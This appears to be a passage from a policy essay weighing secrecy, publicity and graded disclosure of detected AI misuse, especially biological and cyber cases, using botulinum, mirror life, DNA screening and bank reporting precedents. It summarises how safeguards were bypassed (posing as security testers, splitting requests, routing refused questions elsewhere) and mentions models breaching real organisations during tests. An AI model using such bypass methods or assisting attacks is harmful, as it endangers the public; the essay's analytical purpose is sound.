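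Researchers asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to print their papers on a toxin without its genetic sequence, which they feared would help someone make a weapon. The journal waived its usual rule and agreed. In *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) approved of the decision and said they knew of no earlier life-science paper from which details had been removed for security reasons.

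Arnon also withheld the bacterium itself. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for a sample in 2011 and did not get one until January 2014, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014). Federal officials wanted to know whether the national antitoxin stockpile would work. Andreas Rummel, a botulinum researcher in Germany, told NPR that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories diagnose patients. He says that when he asked for it, Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin.

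California's health department initially told journalists, incorrectly, that federal agencies had asked for the toxin's sequence to be kept secret. In *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, Korch (2014) wrote on behalf of the US health department that the government had neither recommended withholding the sequence nor seen the manuscripts.

Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014. By then, early CDC tests suggested that an existing antitoxin worked. The following June, CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reported that researchers at the CDC and the University of Wisconsin had completely neutralised the toxin with existing antitoxins. The toxin was a hybrid of two known types, as Rummel had suspected. Susan Maslanka of the CDC, the study's first author, guessed that Arnon's team had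 used an older, weaker antitoxin.

For more than a year, the published research wrongly suggested that doctors had no treatment for this poison. Secrecy made the mistake harder to find because other laboratories could not repeat the tests.

Arnon's team also withheld the data hazard, the poison's sequence, but created an attention hazard by announcing the discovery. Anyone who read the news learned that a new poison had no known antidote and that its discoverers thought the sequence too dangerous to publish. Bostrom warns that an enemy who notices an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is valuable. Fouchier asked the journalist Helen Branswell why the team had not waited until an antidote existed. Waiting would have hidden the supposed lack of an antidote from attackers, but also from outside researchers such as Rummel, whose doubts proved correct.

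Paul Keim, a former chair of the biosecurity board, defended leaving the sequence out of the journal but thought Arnon's team should have sent it confidentially to qualified laboratories. A reader could accept that criticism and still think the public should have known less.

### Methods and the bare fact

The people who withheld details in the two disputes did not try to hide the discovery itself. The precedents therefore concern only the withholding of methods, and they give even that mixed support. Most of the case for secrecy does not apply to an AI company that announces it stopped some biological misuse attempts this year but withholds everything the users tried and how it noticed.

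The argument about innocent scientists and investigations barely applies to a yearly total, which identifies nobody unless the total is one and the case is recent. The argument about what attackers could learn is also much weaker, because the announcement mentions no line of research or method of detection, though it might still advertise AI models as useful for this kind of work. The fear of a single dangerous reader now depends on the same possibility, because learning only that attempts occur would not enable him to carry one out. It may, however, give him the idea of trying, which is an attention hazard.

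A company cannot withdraw an announcement, however little detail it contains, but secrecy can only protect what people do not already know. After the Journal's investigation and Anthropic's report, another company would reveal very little by admitting that it had also caught people seeking biological weapons. The case for secrecy is much stronger when a company discovers a kind of attack that nobody has discussed in public, because even a one-line description could give the idea away.

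## The case for making misuse attempts public

The argument for publicising misuse attempts is that people could act on the information, even if the company withheld the methods used. A would-be attacker might give up, and another company could look for the same behaviour among its own users. Legislators could change the law, and anyone could ask how well the company's safeguards had worked.

### A deterrent has to be known

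The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked out much of the theory of deterrence during the Cold War, describes deterrence in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) as influencing someone's choices by influencing what he expects us to do. A threat therefore fails if it never reaches him. Schelling gives the example of a parent who shouts "Stop crying or I'll give you something to cry about" at a child who is crying too loudly to hear. He thinks a proper theory of criminal deterrence would consider how much criminals know about the law and about their chances of getting caught.

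By this reasoning, a company that silently bans a user may stop that user but does nothing to discourage the next one. Schelling mostly discusses threats of punishment, but deterrence by denial also depends on expectations, even though a lock or a classifier can stop someone who didn't know about it. Schelling mentions lorries with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. The lock protects the load, and the sign gives a robber a reason not to threaten the driver.

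A published case is evidence that an AI company does investigate and ban users. Companies could issue a general warning without describing any cases, and they already announce that they have filters. But as Schelling points out about military threats in *The Art of Commitment*, saying something does not make it true, and people do not always believe true statements.

Schelling writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the person under threat must also understand which behaviour will bring the harm and which will avoid it. A vaccine researcher who hears only rumours of bans may give up useful work for fear of losing her account. Anthropic's September report would help her only a little, because the company banned the two toxin researchers for their location rather than their work.

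Publishing can also reveal that a deterrent is weak. Anyone who reads about the chikungunya platform learns that Anthropic caught its operator, but also that he was back within days. And people who are frightened off stop telling the chatbot about their projects, so the company loses early insight into dangerous research, which Anthropic cites as a benefit of detection. Schelling's argument proves that a secret deterrent cannot deter, but we need evidence to know whether a public one does.

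### Other defenders can look for the same thing

Cybersecurity companies have published threat intelligence reports for many years. A typical report describes who the attackers seem to be, whom they targeted, and what they did from break-in to theft. It often ends with indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the attackers' web domains, their IP addresses, or the digital fingerprints of their malicious files.

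A hospital's IT department can load these indicators into its firewall to block the attackers before they get in. It can also search its old records for any computer that has contacted one of the listed addresses. The hospital can do both without knowing the company that published the list or having known that it was at risk.

Anthropic's September report includes such a list for a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to impersonate people. In two weeks, Anthropic found over 4,700 invented personas talking to at least 25,000 real users. It published the operation's domains, a network address and the technical names of two apps. It privately gave Apple and Google further details, including how the apps had got through the companies' app reviews.

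Public reports also let defenders combine what they know. In July 2026 Microsoft described a method of stealing data and delivering malware. In September Anthropic reported finding the same method in a suspected Russian espionage operation. The group had broken into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers. Anthropic could add how the group used AI at each stage, which Microsoft would have had trouble seeing from the victims' side.

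The same case shows how published indicators can go out of date. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, and if so rebuilt it until they no longer did. A fingerprint of the old version soon becomes useless against an attacker like this. The security analyst David Bianco argued in 2013, in his "pyramid of pain", that attackers can easily change an address but find it difficult to change how they work. A description of their methods may therefore stay useful for longer than a list of their domains.

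### The espionage report of November 2025

Anthropic published the best-known report of this kind about AI, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), ten months before the biology cases. It describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology firms and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a few successful break-ins. The operators persuaded Claude to take part by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

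Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude's reports included passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days investigating. It banned the accounts and notified the authorities and affected organisations. It said it published the case to help industry, governments and researchers strengthen their defences.

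The report contained no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it offered nothing anyone could act on, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Anthropic's Jacob Klein replied that the company had shared the indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he said.

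Beaumont's criticism is fair as far as network defenders are concerned, because they could not use the report to block this group. But another AI company could learn from the report that hackers were posing as security testers, and look for users doing the same. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said defenders would find it hard to learn from them without examples of the prompts, code and failures.

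Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suspected that the Chinese hackers wanted to be seen, because they used an American company's model when they could have used a private one. If she is right, the report gave them the publicity they wanted. But this is a guess about their motives, and they may have just thought Claude was the best tool.

### Why the biology cases have no indicators

Several of the fraud and cyber cases in the September 2026 report include indicators, but the five biology cases have neither indicators nor the code names that Anthropic gives the groups in most of its other cases. Malpedia, a public library of malware run by a German research institute, files Anthropic's reports under these code names. Defenders can use them to look up a group and find what others have written about it, but they can't do this for the chikungunya platform, which has no code name.

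Anthropic has a good reason to treat the scientists differently from the dating studio, because an email domain or network address could identify a laboratory. This reason is weaker for the platform's operator, who was selling a way around Anthropic's controls. Publishing the platform's domains might have helped hosting companies and smaller AI firms block it, though it could also have advertised the service to new customers or exposed existing ones.

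Anthropic did publish a set of behaviours. For example, the platform sent refused questions to another company's model, and papers from the chikungunya project described the changes to the virus as losses of function. Another AI company can search for behaviour like this without knowing anyone's name. By Bianco's reasoning, such behaviour should also be harder to change than an address, but these users can read the report too, and rewording a paper is not very hard.

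### Does biology have anything like a patch?

Disclosure is especially valuable in computer security because somebody can usually repair the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other firms' software, normally gives the maker 90 days before publishing details of a flaw. The deadline pushes the maker to release a patch, and users then learn from the published details why they should install it.

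Some defences against biological misuse are also software that companies can patch. After finding people using Claude to develop conventional weapons, Anthropic introduced new classifiers for weapons and explosives. An AI company can also change its classifiers when it learns of a new kind of biological misuse, and it may do so sooner if a competitor has described that misuse.

Companies that sell synthetic DNA use a similar defence, software that checks orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in the journal *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that this software missed many of them. The team had privately warned the software's developers, who improved it before the paper came out, though even the improved versions missed about 3% of the sequences most likely to work. Private disclosure was therefore enough to speed up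 a patch to a biological defence.

Human bodies cannot be repaired in this way. The nearest equivalents, such as stocks of medicine and systems that detect outbreaks early, take years to build (Anthropic, *Advanced AI Framework*, 2026). Publishing a misuse attempt speeds them up only if it persuades somebody to pay for them. One researcher's work on venom is unlikely to persuade anyone, but a record of such attempts over several years might.

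### Voters cannot weigh a risk they never see

Governments decide how much to spend on preparing for epidemics, whether DNA companies must screen their orders, and what AI companies must report. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* warns that the public and politicians might not know if a company released a model that could help make biological weapons. It quotes the AI governance researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who argue that deliberate regulation is impossible when the public, and even many experts, have no idea what companies are building.

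Transformer's article is about what models can do and how companies test them. The same argument applies at least as well to misuse, because a misuse attempt is evidence that someone wanted a model's help, and tests can only show that the model could provide it.

Customers and scientists can hardly judge whether a safety measure is worth its drawbacks if they do not know what misuse prompted it. In the chikungunya case, for example, some of the platform's users reached Claude through a service that kept no record of their conversations. Ordinary businesses buy such services to protect confidential information. Anthropic concluded from its cases that offering advanced biological help safely will require keeping some records and checking who users are and where they work. Those measures would reduce customers' privacy and could shut out scientists without a well-known employer.

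Publicity can also mislead voters, as some of the coverage of Anthropic's report may have done, and a legislature that reacts to the most frightening cases may pass a bad law. Anthropic proposes in its framework that companies publish a risk report every six months, which should let readers judge the overall risk much as they would if they had seen everything. Five cases chosen for being notable do not meet this sensible standard, but regular totals with a clear definition of what the company counted would come closer.

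The same framework would require companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the government within 15 days, and would exempt those reports from public records laws. The definition includes the theft of a model and actual catastrophic harm, but not a misuse attempt that ended in a ban. A company could therefore find something like the chikungunya platform and tell neither the government nor the public under the incident rule Anthropic has proposed.

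### The warning about mirror life

Biologists have sometimes chosen to publicise a danger that few people had heard of. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, alongside a technical report of about 300 pages. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but all known life uses the same form of each to build its proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

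The immune system recognises many bacteria by the shape of their molecules, so it might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not control it either. Adamala and her colleagues warned that such an organism could spread widely and cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They asked scientists not to create one, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

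The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria went public early because nobody could make one yet. They thought it would take at least a decade and a great deal of money, so a warning would give an attacker little immediate help and leave time to prevent the danger. A private warning would also have had to reach every laboratory that might one day take up the work, including ones that did not exist yet. Some of them had hoped to create mirror cells themselves, which made their change of mind more persuasive.

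Some scientists doubted that a mirror bacterium would find enough food to spread. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms were still a long way off and that restrictions could hold back useful research. Mirror molecules could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and the December paper supported continuing that work. Telling the world about an organism that might defeat every immune system was also an obvious attention hazard.

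Scientists met in Paris, Manchester and elsewhere in 2025 to discuss where research on mirror life should stop, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating it. It is too early to know whether the warning will prevent anything, but it got people to discuss limits before anyone had created mirror life.

The example supports warning the public about what future AI models may make possible, before attackers can use the warning. It gives weaker support for publishing a particular misuse attempt, because chikungunya and bird flu already exist and the people in Anthropic's cases were working on them at the time. Adamala and her colleagues were also exposing a line of research that some of them had wanted to pursue, whereas an AI company would be exposing its customers.

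### Silence hides a company's own failures

A misuse attempt tests a company's safeguards, but if the company keeps every attempt secret, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards worked. The public learned of ChatGPT's failures, for example, only through the Wall Street Journal. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". He was speaking of safety tests, but the same is true when a company investigates misuse of its own model.

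Anthropic's report includes some findings that reflect badly on the company. Anthropic says that in an Iranian hacking case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but did less well when the user split the work into smaller pieces. Weapons engineers in Yemen got some requests past Anthropic's safeguards, and the company acknowledges that they had already built simulation tools that work without Claude. Few companies would choose to publicise such findings, which makes the rest of the report easier to believe.

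But a company that reports its failures voluntarily can choose which ones to report. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic left out a worse case, and a company with a very embarrassing one has the most reason to keep quiet. The argument is therefore stronger for requiring companies to publish, or for letting an outsider inspect their records, than for voluntary reports. Companies that report honestly also have a reason to want such a requirement, since at present they look worse than competitors who say nothing.

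### Would private sharing be enough?

An opponent of publicity can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a company should tell only the people who need to know. Klein did this with the indicators in November 2025, and Anthropic at first did much the same with the chikungunya platform.

The reply works well against the argument about other defenders. A private message can contain names and technical details that a public report has to leave out, so it is usually more useful to the companies that receive it. However, the sender has to know whom to tell, so private sharing can miss a new AI company, a small DNA supplier abroad, or a university that does not realise its staff are using a banned service. A general description of the behaviour would be enough for them, and that is roughly what Anthropic published.

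A private warning to OpenAI or the police does not answer Schelling's argument, because it cannot discourage a stranger who never hears of it. But a company can discourage would-be attackers publicly with very little detail. An attacker has to believe that the company is likely to catch him, which does not require knowing which virus someone else was studying.

Private briefings exclude voters. A government could brief a few legislators in private, as governments do with intelligence, and they might write a better law as a result. But they would still have to defend its costs in public without being able to explain why it was needed. Publishing totals, trends and a few anonymised cases would give voters most of what they need to judge the law.

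Private sharing could expose a company's failures only if the recipient were independent and free to act on what it learned. A rival AI company is a poor choice because it has failures of its own and may not want anyone to start asking about them. An inspector with access to all the records could expose failures better than the public can. Anthropic's framework proposes independent evaluators who would see unredacted risk reports and publish their own verdicts, so even under this arrangement the public would be told how well the company had done.

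## The case for telling different audiences different amounts

Some of the people quoted so far were defending a third position, graded disclosure. Paul Keim, the former biosecurity board chair, would have kept the botulinum sequence out of the journal but sent it to qualified laboratories. Anthropic's Jacob Klein gave technical indicators to firms he trusted and withheld them from everyone else.

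Supporters of graded disclosure think the public should get some account of the danger, even if it is only a sentence. This distinguishes them from people who favour secrecy, who can agree to tell the police and still think the public should hear nothing. Supporters of graded disclosure also think some details should never go beyond the people who can act on them, which many advocates of publicity would accept only reluctantly.

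This approach works only if those who receive the fuller account keep it confidential, the right people are among them, and the public has some reason to believe the shorter version.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) is the closest thing AI developers have to a shared rule. It sorts what a company learns from testing a model's biological abilities into three tiers. The proposal came out of expert discussions and reflects the thinking of the Forum's member companies, so the companies had a large part in writing their own rules.

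- **Tier 1, the public.** A company should publish the question it asked, the general area of biology, the type of test, the main results and the study's limitations. It should also give an example task, after removing anything hazardous, such as the name of a virus.
- **Tier 2, trusted networks.** Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers and key suppliers can also receive detailed methods, a full interpretation of the results and a complete account of how an attack might unfold. For the most destructive threats, even that account should stay mostly private.
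- **Tier 3, those who must act.** Specific ways to exploit a model go only to people who need them for a decision, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency. Training data and private test questions also belong here.

Eight of the 18 types of information can change tier depending on the result. A company would normally name the model it tested, for example, but should withhold the name if the test found a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the company may publish little more than the overall level of risk. A company may later share a weakness more widely, once it has fixed it or after a set time, such as 12 months.

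By default, information reaches a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard. The Frontier Model Forum also reports that some experts want more openness when a company claims its model cannot do something dangerous, so that outsiders can check the claim. Both ideas are reasonable, but together they mean the public would learn the most when companies report that their models lack dangerous capabilities.

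The proposal also gives conflicting advice about publicly available models. It recommends naming such a model so that outside security experts can help, but elsewhere recommends withholding the name of any model with a dangerous weakness. Most misuse attempts that a company detects involve publicly available models, so the conflict would come up often.

### What the tiers would mean for a misuse attempt

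The tiers cover test results, and nobody has officially extended them to misuse attempts. Applied to the four kinds of content a company holds after detecting one, they would come out roughly like this:

| Kind of content | Public | Trusted network | Those who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| That attempts occur | Regular totals, with a definition of what the company counted | Totals for each line of research | Nothing further |
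| What happened in the case | The general field and roughly how much the model helped | The organism or toxin, and a detailed assessment | Hazardous techniques |
| Who was involved | At most, the type of user | Account details that would help another company recognise the user | Name, institution and country |
| How the company detected it | Broad patterns of behaviour | Specific signals | Any weakness in the safeguards that is still open |

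The original has no equivalent of the row about people, because a safety test has no suspect. Test results can also wait while a committee decides who should see them, whereas the police may need a suspect's name the same day.

Anthropic's September report mostly fits the table. The clearest exception is the orthopoxvirus case, where Anthropic named the model and explained why its classifier had not blocked the work. By the Forum's standard, a specific weakness like that should stay private until the company has fixed it or enough time has passed. Anthropic says it used its findings to improve its safeguards but does not say whether it fixed this weakness. A fix may not be possible, since a classifier cannot determine a scientist's intentions. In that case, the Forum's standard would keep the problem from the public until enough time had passed.

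### How banks report their customers

American banks have reported suspicious customers confidentially for decades. A bank must file a suspicious activity report if it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves the proceeds of crime or has no apparent lawful purpose. It has 30 days to file after detecting the activity, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, and must telephone the authorities immediately if the matter is urgent. The report goes to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which keeps a database that investigators can search.

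The bank must not tell the customer that it has filed a report. An employee who deliberately tells the customer can go to prison for up to five years. In return, the law protects the bank if the customer sues over the report. Banks that register with FinCEN may warn each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism, but may not reveal that a report exists.

Financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports with FinCEN in the 2023 financial year. The public sees none of them, but FinCEN publishes totals that anyone can break down by type of suspicion, state and kind of business. It also issues advisories that describe warning signs.

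The biggest difference is that a bank reports its suspicion and leaves investigators to judge whether it is serious, whereas OpenAI first decides for itself whether the risk is imminent and credible. Under a rule like the one for banks, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the user who asked how to make ricin and talked about killing their parents.

Banks also have more freedom over timing. The police can ask a bank in writing to keep an account open so that they can monitor it, but an AI company gives up that chance if it bans a user immediately. Leaving a suspected poisoner with access to a capable model is riskier than leaving a suspected fraudster with a current account. Even so, an AI company could report the user first and agree with the police when to ban him.

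A low threshold for reporting produces many useless reports. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks and wants them to file fewer reports, found that law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports from the banks in its survey. Biological cases should be far rarer, so reports of them probably would not overwhelm investigators. The secrecy is harder to defend when the bank's suspicion is wrong. If an AI company wrongly reported a virologist, she might have a visa or grant delayed and never learn why, so she would have no chance to explain her work.

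AI companies have only part of this system. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities. The clearest public example in 2026 of companies sharing information about biological threats is Anthropic's warning to other companies about the chikungunya platform. By early October, no AI company appears to have published rules for these warnings, such as what should trigger one or whether the recipient must act on it. Outsiders can't tell whether the recipients of Anthropic's warning banned the platform's users, or whether they have ever sent Anthropic a warning.

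### A weakness in DNA screening

The Microsoft-led team that found a gap in DNA screening told different audiences different amounts throughout. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) describes how the team used AI to redesign 72 dangerous proteins and ran the redesigned versions through four screening programs. The team worked entirely on computers and did not make any of the toxins.

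Besides warning the software's developers, the team privately told other biosecurity specialists and helped improve and retest the programs. *Science* published the paper about two years after the project began. The paper gives the public the main finding, the general method and the success rate after the repair, but leaves out the redesigned sequences and some of the code.

Other scientists can apply for the missing material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva. They must say who they are, where they work and what they want the data for. If reviewers approve the request, the applicant signs an agreement on how they will use the material. IBBIS sorts the files by how hazardous they are, so a researcher who needs only the less sensitive ones does not receive everything. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to keep the service going.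 The rules also allow for releasing files that are no longer dangerous, and for finding another custodian if IBBIS closes.

The journals had nothing like this during the bird flu dispute. IBBIS might also have helped with the botulinum sequence, because the German researcher Andreas Rummel could have applied to somebody with no stake in the discovery.

The precedent is encouraging, but it was an easier case than most misuse attempts will be. The people who found the weakness were trying to fix it and had no evidence that anyone was exploiting it, so they could reasonably work in secret. In a misuse attempt, at least one possible attacker already knows what he tried. Secrecy still stops others from learning it, but a long delay in warning other companies leaves them exposed to him.

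The repair also had limited reach. A handful of developers make most of the screening software, but some DNA companies do not screen their orders at all.

### Risk reports with an outside reader

Anthropic removes some passages from the reports it publishes on the dangers of its own models, but it has shown METR the missing text from several of these reports. METR judges whether the full evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion, then publishes its verdict. The arrangement began with a pilot in 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that METR received drafts both with and without the redactions. "Sabotage" here means an AI model undermining the organisation that uses it.

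For a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR read five passages that the public could not see. It also received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

By April 2026 Anthropic also planned to ask all reviewers whether its redactions were appropriate. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that its technical staff and an internal "Stress-Testing Team" can read the redacted text, and that some outside reviewers will too. Asking about the redactions matters because a company can support its conclusion and still hide something the public should know.

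METR has shown that it will criticise Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support rating the danger from AI automating scientific research as "very low". Part of the case rested on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. A reader who saw only Anthropic's summary could not have found the counting mistake.

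There is also some evidence that outsiders find weaknesses when companies give them access to unpublished material. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States found ways round non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, which the companies then strengthened.

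Charnock and colleagues propose much the same structure for models that companies use internally, with summaries for the public and the sensitive details for regulators and trusted outsiders. They accept that a company could still be embarrassed if a regulator dislikes what it finds, but for the public that scrutiny is one of the main benefits.

METR's reviews are a model for reviewing misuse attempts, though they dealt with sabotage and automated research. Andrew Weber and Susan Monarez, the two outside experts, read Anthropic's September report before its release, but neither appears to have published a review of what Anthropic left out.

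### The redactions of 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* lists one appendix in its table of contents only as "[Appendix redacted]". Readers can tell from that title that something is missing, but not what it was about.

The August report drew a more specific complaint from one of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages, and asked it to check whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. According to The Next Web, the model's review called the section it examined largely faithful, but objected that Anthropic had completely removed one of the most informative incidents about how well its models follow their intended values. The review said "the public record is poorer for its absence" and that Anthropic could have included an abstracted version.

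Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. Even so, outsiders who haven't seen the incident can't judge whether a more abstract description would have been safe to publish. The reviewer was also Anthropic's own product, and it finished its review in 24 minutes. The incident concerned the model's behaviour rather than biology, but the criticism applies directly to misuse attempts. Companies often have a choice between publishing everything about a case and publishing nothing, and a single general sentence may be safer than full details and more useful than silence.

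Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but did not. The AI commentator Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks it should next time. He had doubted that these reports would be worth much, but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed several embarrassing failures it could have kept quiet about. He still worries because Anthropic describes these failures as only a "representative sample", so his favourable view assumes the company has not left out the worst.

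Redactions are also hard to trust when companies mix safety and business reasons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says the internal version contains more about proprietary information, details that could help attackers, and unfinished analysis. Only the details that could help attackers are an information hazard. Companies could label each gap with its reason, as American government agencies generally do when they redact documents released under the Freedom of Information Act. A label would not prove the reason was honest, but it would give an outside reviewer a specific claim to check.

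### Leaks and missing recipients

Confidential systems leak. In September 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published stories based on more than 2,100 secret bank reports leaked by a FinCEN official, who was sentenced to six months in prison. The leak showed that large banks had kept moving money, sometimes for years, for customers they had themselves reported as suspicious. Confidentiality had therefore protected the banks' reputations as well as the investigations.

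The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients, by the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with a hundred. These numbers are only illustrative, but they support giving the most hazardous details to very few people. Graded disclosure also limits the damage from a leak, because recipients can reveal only what they were given.

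A public summary can reveal withheld details even if nothing leaks. Anthropic did not name the country in its case about venom molecules, but it mentioned that "international compliance assessments" raise concerns about work on the same class of toxins there. Governments publish some assessments of this kind, so a reader might be able to narrow down the country by comparing them. Whoever checks the redactions should try to work out the missing details in the same way before the report is published.

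Sharing warnings only within a small circle also leaves gaps that a blocked user can look for. If the competitor that received the chikungunya platform's refused questions belongs to the trusted network, a private warning may stop them. But a user who wants weaker safeguards has good reason to choose a company outside the network, or an open-weight model that no company monitors.

Chinese developers are the hardest to include. In its September report, Anthropic accuses several of them of secretly copying Claude's abilities on a large scale, and it would be reluctant to send those companies the details of its biological safeguards. It could still send them a short description of a dangerous user's behaviour, perhaps through a government, or publish one.

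IBBIS offers another partial answer. Klein's list of trusted firms includes only those Anthropic has thought of, but an unknown laboratory or a small AI company can apply to IBBIS for access. Somebody has to check the applicants, however, and a malicious scientist with a respectable employer might pass. Applicants also have to know that there is something to ask for, which is a good reason to publish at least the fact that a problem exists.

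### Too much secrecy, and summaries nobody can check

Officials usually get into more trouble for releasing a dangerous secret than for keeping a harmless one. Thomas Kean, who led the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, said that about three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been secret. An AI company could also keep too much secret, especially under a rule that requires high confidence before anything is shared with a wider audience.

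A time limit makes disclosure the default after 12 months, so anyone who wants to keep the secret longer has to give a reason. This would suit a weakness in a classifier, which the company can repair or replace, but would be much less suitable for a hazardous biological technique, which could be just as dangerous ten years later. IBBIS ties release to whether the material is still hazardous, which seems a better test for biology, provided that someone rechecks the files.

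The most serious problem with graded disclosure is that the public cannot check a summary. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, listed questions the company had not fully answered, including whether it could now confirm that these were the only such incidents in the 141,006 test runs it had reviewed. If a member of Congress cannot establish whether a list is complete, an ordinary reader of a misuse report is very unlikely to be able to.

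Biology has the same problem. In a critique of Anthropic's finding on the chemical and biological risk from Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urges the company to develop new tests with third parties and conduct independent risk assessments. More detail in a public report would not entirely solve the problem, because the evidence needed to settle the question may be too hazardous to print.

An outside reviewer can check such evidence without publishing it. For misuse attempts, the reviewer would need access to the company's full list of cases so that it could choose which to examine. It could then tell the public whether the total was right, whether the published cases were typical and whether safety justified each omission. METR already answers similar questions about risk reports, but only when Anthropic invites it to, and a company with something to hide could avoid review by not asking for it.

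## Does publicity attract attackers or discourage them?

News of a foiled attempt could give some readers the idea of misusing an AI model and convince others that they would fail. Nobody appears to have measured either effect for biological misuse. But a simple model of these effects can show how large each would have to be to matter, and research on terrorism and ordinary crime gives some idea of whether they are that large.

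### An illustrative model

Let *N* be the number of people who consider an attempt, *a* the share of them who try it on a model that the company monitors, and *d* the share of those attempts that the company detects. Then:

undetected attempts = *N* × *a* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that when a company keeps misuse attempts secret, 100 people consider an attempt, 20% of them try, and the company detects 80% of the tries. Four attempts go undetected (100 × 0.20 × 0.20). If the company instead publishes the attempts it finds without revealing how it found them, ten more people might consider one, but only 15% of the 110 try, so the number of undetected attempts falls to 3.3. If the reports also reveal enough about the company's methods to cut detection to 60%, the number rises to 6.6.

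| | *N* | *a* | *d* | Detected | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 100 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 16 | 4 |
| Case reports | 110 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 13.2 | 3.3 |
| Case reports that leak methods | 110 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 9.9 | 6.6 |

If detection stays at 80%, publicity helps as long as *a* falls below about 0.18. A 9% fall in the share of people who try is therefore enough to cancel a 10% rise in the number who consider it. If *a* falls to 0.15, detection has to stay above about 76%, so it can fall by only about four percentage points. The result is sensitive to detection because few attempts go undetected at the start. At 80% detection, each one-point drop adds 5% to the undetected attempts, and at 95% detection, a five-point drop would double them.

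The company sees only the attempts it detects. These fall from 16 to 13.2 when publicity works and to 9.9 when it backfires, so staff could easily mistake the worst outcome for the best.

The model gives a curious student and a trained virologist equal weight, although the virologist is far more dangerous. It also leaves out what people do after they decide against using a monitored AI model, such as switching to an unmonitored one.

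### Al-Qaeda and the bag of sugar

The best evidence that publicity can attract attackers comes from one of two computers that Alan Cullison of the Wall Street Journal bought in Kabul in 2001. The seller claimed they had come from the office of Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. The Taipei Times (2002) reported that a US intelligence official had confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used one of them.

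It held a message to Atef from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, dated 15 April 1999. Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. In a 2009 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote him as saying of these weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He wrote that the enemy had done this by repeatedly voicing concern that they were simple to make from materials anyone could get. Al-Qaeda started its programme the next month.

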